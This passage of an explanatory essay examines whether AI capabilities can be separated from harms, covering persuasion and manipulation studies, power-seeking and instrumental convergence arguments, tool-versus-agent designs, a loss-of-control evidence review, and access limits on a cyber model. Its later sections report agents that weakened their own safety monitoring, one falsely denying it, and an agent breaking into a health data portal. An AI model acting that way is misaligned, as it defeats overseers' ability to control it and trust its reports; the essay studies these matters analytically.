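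Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. According to Maier, the company claims that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. If so, defenders have had some time to use those stronger models to find and fix flaws in their software. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on defenders using that time. A large bank can scan its software the week a new model comes out, but a small hospital with twenty-year-old programs may have nobody to run the scan or install the fixes.

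## Can AI argue and explain well without being able to manipulate?

On the evidence so far, AI probably can't argue and explain well without also being able to manipulate. A model that is good at explaining things seems to be good at misleading people too, if it tries. Developers have had some success in training models not to try, and they can avoid training that makes a model more persuasive. But as with hacking, the harmful use draws on skills that the useful one needs.

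### What a teacher and a swindler have in common

Persuasion is a deliberate effort to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) divides it into rational persuasion, which openly engages the listener's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by getting the listener to believe something false. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes much the same distinction but uses the word "persuasion" only for the honest kind, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

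Suppose a nurse wants a father to have his daughter vaccinated, and a swindler wants to sell him a useless remedy instead. Both need to know enough about the disease to answer his questions. Both have to work out whether he is worried about side effects or cost, and reply in words he can follow. The swindler also has to keep his lies consistent and hide his motive, but a model probably gets some practice at these extra skills whenever it writes a crime story or plays a character.

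Even a model that hasn't been told to persuade can change people's minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. One version had no instruction to persuade and offered only relevant facts and counterarguments. It still reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, not detectably less than the original. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference either. The version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Removing the facts would also make a model a bad teacher, so this is some evidence that persuading and explaining are hard to separate.

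The same ability can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it.

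### Nine tests of persuasion

If honest argument and manipulation depend on the same ability, the models that are best at one should also be best at the other. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven of the tests, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, plays the person to be persuaded.

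They also gave each model a capability score based on two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions. They correlated this score with the results of each persuasion test, as Ren and colleagues had done with safety benchmarks. The table leaves out the ninth test, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate, because its rankings weren't stable enough.

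| Test | What the model has to do | Kind | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 90% |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments for a speech | Rational | 65% |
| Reduce Meat | Talk someone into eating less meat | Rational | 63% |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rational | 58% |
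| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 58% |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant person to agree to something harmless | Rational | 50% |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | Manipulative | −4% |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulative | −57% |

Scores on five of the tests clearly correlate with capability, including one of the manipulative ones. Benign Request is borderline, since 95% of random orderings of fifteen models would give a correlation between −52% and 52%.

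The models' rankings for persuasiveness were only weakly related across tests. The average correlation between any two of the eight rational and manipulative tests was 25%, and seven different models came first across all nine tests. This probably isn't due to chance, because the rankings were much the same when the researchers split each of the eight tests into halves. The five rational tests were moderately correlated with one another (56%), while the three manipulative tests were hardly correlated with one another (3%) or with the rational ones (6%). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

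Anthropic's model ranked high for argument, but it often scored badly on manipulation because it refused to do the task. These rankings therefore don't show that it was unable to manipulate.

### Refusing and failing

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average agreement between tests from 25% to 34%.

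Models also refused in less obvious ways. In False Claim, each model was asked to write misleading paragraphs about 120 factual questions, using eleven strategies for each, such as an appeal to authority. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting such corrections as refusals, refusal rates ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models refused more often, so they scored lower on this test.

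The ranking changed a lot when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. The models that declined most often now seemed best at misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these paragraphs, compared with a median of 63%.

A better manipulator can get a lower score if it declines more often. Assuming that a paragraph that corrects the claim never misleads anyone, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds in 91% of the 36% that don't correct it, or roughly 33% of all its paragraphs. A model that declined only 12% of the time and misled the listener at the median rate would succeed in 63% of the other 88%, or roughly 55% of all its paragraphs.

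So the score combines the ability to mislead with the propensity to do it. A small model may score low because its paragraphs are unconvincing, and a large one because its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who can get round the large model's refusals can still use its ability to mislead. Developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training, as Dementaviciute and colleagues point out, but academic researchers usually have to test the released version.

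The 91% should be interpreted cautiously because GPT-5.6 Sol may have complied mainly where the false claim was more believable, which would have made its task easier. The listener was also a small language model, and the fact that it repeated a false answer from a paragraph it had just read doesn't show that a person would believe the paragraph. With only eight reliable tests, the researchers couldn't rule out that the split between rational and manipulative tests arose by chance.

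A model's willingness to manipulate also seems to vary by task. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zaman and colleagues of six models in six simulated settings. Which models manipulated most in one setting was almost no help in predicting which would do so in another. A developer who trains a model not to run scams therefore shouldn't assume that it will also refuse to write false evidence.

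### What makes a chatbot persuasive to people

Experiments with people can help show how much persuasiveness comes with general capability and how much comes from special training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

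Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to add. The difference came from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and the company may have made the model more persuasive without meaning to.

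They also trained models to be persuasive. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Leading companies' models gained much less, 0.6 points on average.

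A developer who left this step out of the small model would therefore cut its persuasive effect by a third. The model would lose no accuracy, since the step reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points across the open-weight models. This part of persuasiveness is close to a by-product that can be removed separately. The other 6 points of persuasive effect came from a model with ordinary chat training and an instruction to persuade.

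The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and found that telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. It similarly attributes their persuasiveness to the number of supporting claims they produced, rather than to mastery of psychological manipulation.

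However, only 81% of the claims in the British experiments were accurate, and the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive training, prompt and personal information would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that one large Llama model, when told to use fabricated information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a developer could perhaps make a model more honest without making it less persuasive, at least when it argues for positions that plenty of true facts support.

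### Against trained human persuaders

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves. Some of them later had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

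| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

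This was close to a removal test. The limit cut the AI's effect on opinions by about 30%, but participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and so did their ratings of the AI's arguments. A regulator who imposed such a limit would make the chatbot less persuasive, but probably also worse at teaching.

Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and they were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when it made more false claims. This makes rational persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell whether each claim persuaded people a little or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people were responding to the length of the list, a chatbot could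 bypass their reasoning even while using true facts.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, and a fake charity could make the same kind of appeal.

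Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the political issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on new donations either.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot, which is closer to manipulation, and found much less effect. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used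 an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

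The trial is better evidence about the covert chatbot's opportunity to persuade than about its ability. The chatbot could argue only when its user mentioned the subject, and the open conversation's effect had less time to fade because that conversation came later. A swindler can raise the subject at any time and needs to convince only a few of the people they contact. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models.

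### Is persuasiveness an optional extra?

If persuasiveness were a separate skill that developers choose to train, they could leave it out and still sell a good assistant. Their choices do affect how persuasive a model is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In the 2025 experiments, Grok-3 was also less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, although it had probably used about twelve times as much training computation.

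But even the least persuasive companies' models still persuade people. Chen and colleagues found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. One small model's effect was a third smaller without special training, and the remaining effect seems to come from knowing many facts and presenting them clearly. Developers can't remove those abilities without making the model worse at answering questions.

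For manipulation, the evidence better fits the view that the ability stays in the model and training only discourages its use. The models that most often declined to write false evidence were among the best at it when they complied. Nobody in these studies tried to remove the ability itself, so a better method may exist. But data filtering doesn't look promising, because examples of deception are scattered through all kinds of ordinary text, as insults are.

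Developers may have more success with honesty. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. An accuracy rule barely limits a teacher, who has true facts to use, but it rules out much of what someone arguing for a false conclusion would say. The rule doesn't stop a model from presenting facts selectively. A chatbot could accurately list every known side effect of a vaccine and never mention the disease it prevents.

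## Can AI be good at planning and acting without being dangerous?

An AI that is good at making and carrying out plans can also carry out dangerous ones, and there is no known way to remove only that ability. An AI that has the ability won't necessarily be inclined to use it. Some researchers think that good planners will tend to gather power whatever their goals, while others think this would happen only if developers gave them bad goals. Developers could avoid part of the danger by building systems that advise people but don't act on their own, though customers seem to want systems that act.

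### Why different plans share the same steps

Suppose one agent has the task of raising a shop's sales and another has to find a malaria vaccine. The goals have nothing in common, but the plans probably do:

1. Both agents can do more with extra money, computing power and information.
2. Both do better if they keep several options open, in case the first one fails.
3. Neither can finish if somebody switches it off or gives it a different task.
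4. So an agent that is good at working out what would help will find, for almost any goal, that it helps to gain resources, keep its options open and stay switched on.

This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

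It is hard to dispute that the skills that make an agent useful could also make it dangerous. An agent that looks after a website has to notice when a server is about to fail and move the work to another machine. The same skill would let it escape a shutdown its operator intended. An agent that can negotiate a good price for computing power for its owner could also negotiate one for itself. The inference that agents are therefore likely to use their skills in these ways is much more controversial.

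### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. A simplified version of the paper's example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent can switch itself off, go left into a room with one place to stay, or go right into a room with two. It can't turn back, and the value it gets depends only on where it ends up. We can assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final places in 24 ways, and count how often each first move is best.

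| First move | Places to end up | Orders in which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 cases, although none of the values has anything to do with survival. The proof takes any order in which switching off is best and swaps its value with that of one of the places on the right, which makes staying on best. Every order in which switching off is best therefore has a partner in which staying on is best, so switching off can never be the more common choice.

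Turner and colleagues proved this for much larger environments with certain symmetries. In *Pac-Man*, one of their examples, the game ends on a single final screen if a ghost catches the player, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes therefore favour staying alive, including many that ignore the game's own score.

They define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

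Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from then on, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that has switched itself off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of the two states' rewards.

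The theorem assumes an agent that always makes the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states that it can fully observe. Real agents don't always choose best or see everything, but Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the work to less perfect decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience. The theorem also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards. This assumption matters more here because developers don't choose goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

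### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how much the result depends on how one draws the map. It replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten places to stay, the example above has thirteen final places, and entering Dreamland is best for ten-thirteenths, or 77%, of the possible orders of preference. The same reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland.

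A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike because it would see them as much the same. That is more believable, but then we can infer little about which states an agent will prefer from the number it can reach.

Turner has since rejected this use of his work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists both power-seeking papers as examples. He quotes a comparison with networks trained to add four-digit numbers. These networks learn to add, even though nearly all the possible rules that fit their training examples give wrong answers to new sums. Counting rules would wrongly predict failure because training heavily favours some rules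 over others, and it may do the same with goals.

Even for an agent with randomly chosen goals, keeping options open is different from staying alive or gaining power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In one example, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and it must eventually take one, nine of its ten possible plans begin with waiting, so it will probably wait. But suppose it must choose between a safe exit that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with the roulette, so a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its life.

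Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, allow more choices later, or keep its present desires intact. Only the last tendency was on Bostrom's list, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes it, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, better technology or survival, and he concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

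Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. As Gallow points out, a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to make it, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk quickly has no reason to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk. Thorstad adds that a person who wants money usually won't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Anyone arguing that instrumental convergence leads to disaster has to show that many agents would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more sympathetic to the argument, compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy all their rivals.

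Part of the argument holds despite these objections. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and how reliably. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually still choose to do nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the argument is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it is of little use for predicting what an agent that books flights will do, and more useful for future systems that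 could realistically outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### Are bad goals a separate defect?

If agents are dangerous only when they have bad goals, a developer could remove the danger by correcting the goals, while keeping the agent's skill at planning. People disagree about whether this would work mainly because they disagree about how good the goals have to be.

Those who expect strong convergence think a small mistake in a very capable agent's goal could make the agent dangerous. A goal that looks harmless may still give such an agent reasons to gather resources and prevent interference. Developers would therefore have to get the goal almost exactly right, and they might not find out that they had failed until the agent had a chance to act. On this view, better planning makes every remaining mistake more dangerous, so the risk grows with capability even if capability doesn't cause the mistakes.

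Thorstad replies that most mistakes are harmless. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a wrong goal, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. Training sometimes produces worse errors. In one experiment he describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks such errors are less likely in models that have learned from a large part of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

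That conversation is evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weak evidence about what an agent with real tools would do, because a model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence argument, says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

How developers train agents may matter more than the number of possible goals. Turner doesn't expect a model to develop hidden goals just because it has learned to predict text and been lightly trained to be helpful. He is more worried about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large projects. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Companies now train their leading models to complete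 long tasks, partly by rewarding success, so his earlier reassurance applies less well to those models.

### Keeping the competence and limiting the agency

Several proposals would provide most of what people want from AI without a general-purpose agent that pursues its own long-term plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among many AI services. Each service has a bounded task, a limited budget and a deadline, and stops when it delivers its result. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, another look for weaknesses and a third estimate the costs, and an engineer would then choose among the designs. Together the services could be as capable as a single superintelligent agent, but none would need a goal beyond its own task.

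This should work well when people can divide a job into parts and check the results. It would probably work less well when the parts depend on one another, as in repairing a large program whose faults appear only when everything runs together. The services also need a coordinator, and if that coordinator is an AI with a long-term goal, most of the original problem returns.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed a "Scientist AI" that wouldn't act at all. One part would develop theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate how uncertain their results are. Developers would train the system to explain the world and wouldn't reward it for achieving goals. Researchers could ask it which drug is most likely to work and then run the trial themselves.

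Bengio and his colleagues would also use the system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high. The threshold would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the guardrail allows any action with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

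A system that only answers questions can still become part of an agent. A short program could ask it which action would be most likely to raise a shop's sales, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Tarsney describes language agents similarly, with a person supplying an objective, the model making a plan, and software carrying it out. A non-agentic design may therefore remove a system's inclination to pursue goals but leave most of its ability to plan for them. The system's safety then depends partly on who is allowed to connect it to tools.

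Another approach is to allow some agency but avoid building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous, but it isn't general or especially intelligent. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, but it doesn't act on its own. A self-driving car might one day drive better than any person and still pose little risk of escaping human control, because it can only drive.

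Developers can limit an AI agent's autonomy by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't reach the outside world. They can also try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous fields to limit its generality, and give simple questions to a weaker model to limit intelligence. How much these limits reduce an AI's usefulness depends on the task. A biologist who only needs protein shapes doesn't need AlphaFold to send email, but a company that wants an AI to run a whole research project needs autonomy, generality and intelligence together.

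### Do agents beat tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to agents. Branwen reasoned that a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a competitor who lets the AI act directly will be faster and pay less in wages. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think should learn more than one that passively receives examples.

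The products of 2026 support the economic part. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to people paying $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Setting up an account doesn't show that someone uses the agent much or finds it better than a chatbot, but companies clearly expect people to pay for an AI that acts.

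The claim that agents become more intelligent in general has less support. When Moonshot trained its Kimi model further, the model's scores rose far more on long computer tasks than on expert questions. This is only one model, but the result suggests that practice at acting may mostly make a model better at acting. If so, a tool might answer a scientist's questions nearly as well as an agent, and fall far behind only when someone wants a long job done from start to finish.

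Customers may also accept something between a tool and an unrestricted agent. Suppose a task takes 200 actions and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Approving all of them would take almost seven hours, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If only five are hard to reverse, such as payments or deletions, approving those takes ten minutes. That might still provide much of the safety of approving every action, as long as the agent or its software can identify which ones need approval.

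### What studies of loss of control have found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

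| Property | Judgement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, with several independent demonstrations in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation and learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
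| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Two studies with opposite results |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The most careful study found evidence against it |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Most of the 19 studies found warning signs, but none did well on realism, and the settings were so artificial that the results might not carry over to real use. For the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. Testing whether an AI can survive on the internet, for example, would require releasing it there.

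The studies examined systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. The review probably includes too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. So the review doesn't confirm that good planners seek power, but it is poor evidence that they don't.

The finding on situational awareness already looks doubtful for newer models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model may do this without knowing much else about itself, so the two findings don't directly conflict. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which makes every other reassuring result less reliable.

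### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Incidents in real use are not artificial, as tests can be, but they are harder to interpret. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

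Four days after that count, OpenAI described two more cases that bear on the argument about planning. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

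Over-persistence would mean that the agent was trying too hard to finish its task. Training rewards an agent for getting past error messages, missing files and failed attempts, so it may come to treat a monitor as another obstacle, without any general aim of escaping oversight. The motive would be benign, but an agent that removes safeguards whenever they are in its way could still do a lot of damage.

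Or the agents may have misunderstood what they had permission to do. An employee who asks an agent to tidy up background programs probably doesn't mean the security software, but an agent that takes the request literally might include it. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions would prevent many such mistakes with little loss of usefulness.

The most worrying possibility is that an agent weakened the monitoring to gain more freedom later, as the convergence argument predicts. The false denial fits this explanation, but a model may also deny something because it has lost track of what it did, or because its training rewarded reports of work that went smoothly. Two cases can't settle which explanation is right, and they can't show how common the behaviour is without the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble.

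Developers could test these explanations by repeating the tasks with small changes. If the agent leaves the monitor alone when the monitor doesn't slow its work, over-persistence is the likely cause. If the agent stops disabling the monitor once someone states plainly that it must stay on, the agent probably misunderstood the original instruction. It would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking if the agent disabled a monitor that didn't slow its work, despite a clear order, and did so more often when it thought nobody would check. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence, since the agent might have recognised the test.

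If over-persistence is the cause, the fault is closely related to a trait customers want, since an agent that gives up at the first error is of little use. A developer might still be able to train an agent to keep trying after a technical failure but stop and ask when it reaches a limit a person has set. To measure how much usefulness this training removes, the developer would have to count how many ordinary tasks the more cautious agent leaves unfinished and how often it asks for permission it already has.

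## Can limits on use remove a harm that stays in the model?

Limits on use can remove much of a harm while the ability behind it stays in the model, provided that the harm depends on a person with bad intentions and the developer controls who gets access. Hospitals similarly keep morphine at full strength but control who receives it. A risk tied to capability inside a model may therefore be separable from it in the wider system of customers, filters, laboratories and possible victims. But these limits weaken once anyone can download the model, and checking users does nothing about an AI that causes harm by itself.

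### The same email from a manager or a thief

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that people are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model is not given, and the reader's real manager could send the same words. To make the model refuse every phishing email, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

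Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Looking up where someone works and writing them a persuasive message are ordinary tasks, and only the attacker's software combines them into an attack. A developer could let the model read users' files and messages to judge their intentions, but this would create a new store of private data that criminals could steal.

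Engineers in older fields already judge a system's safety under the conditions in which it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that a safety engineer assesses a self-driving car together with the roads and speed limits it will encounter. But researchers studying the most advanced AI models usually assess what a model could do in any setting.

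Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. A model can't tell whether an adult in a nude picture consented to it, so many developers refuse all such requests, because users lose little. Because this exception depends on how much users lose, the disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some measures belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The original essay is also mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it makes sense to study the model to understand harm from wrong medical advice.

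### Access for vetted users

A developer can offer a dangerous ability only to people it has checked. OpenAI did this with a security model in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

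According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, using the same surrounding software, built exploits for 166. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to have more of this skill rather than trying to remove it.

Restricting access mainly hurts defenders who can't get approval, since most people have no use for a tool that breaks into Linux. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that large companies rely on free software whose volunteer maintainers have no corporate security budget. If the vetting favours big firms, a volunteer may have to defend widely used code without the best tool for checking it.

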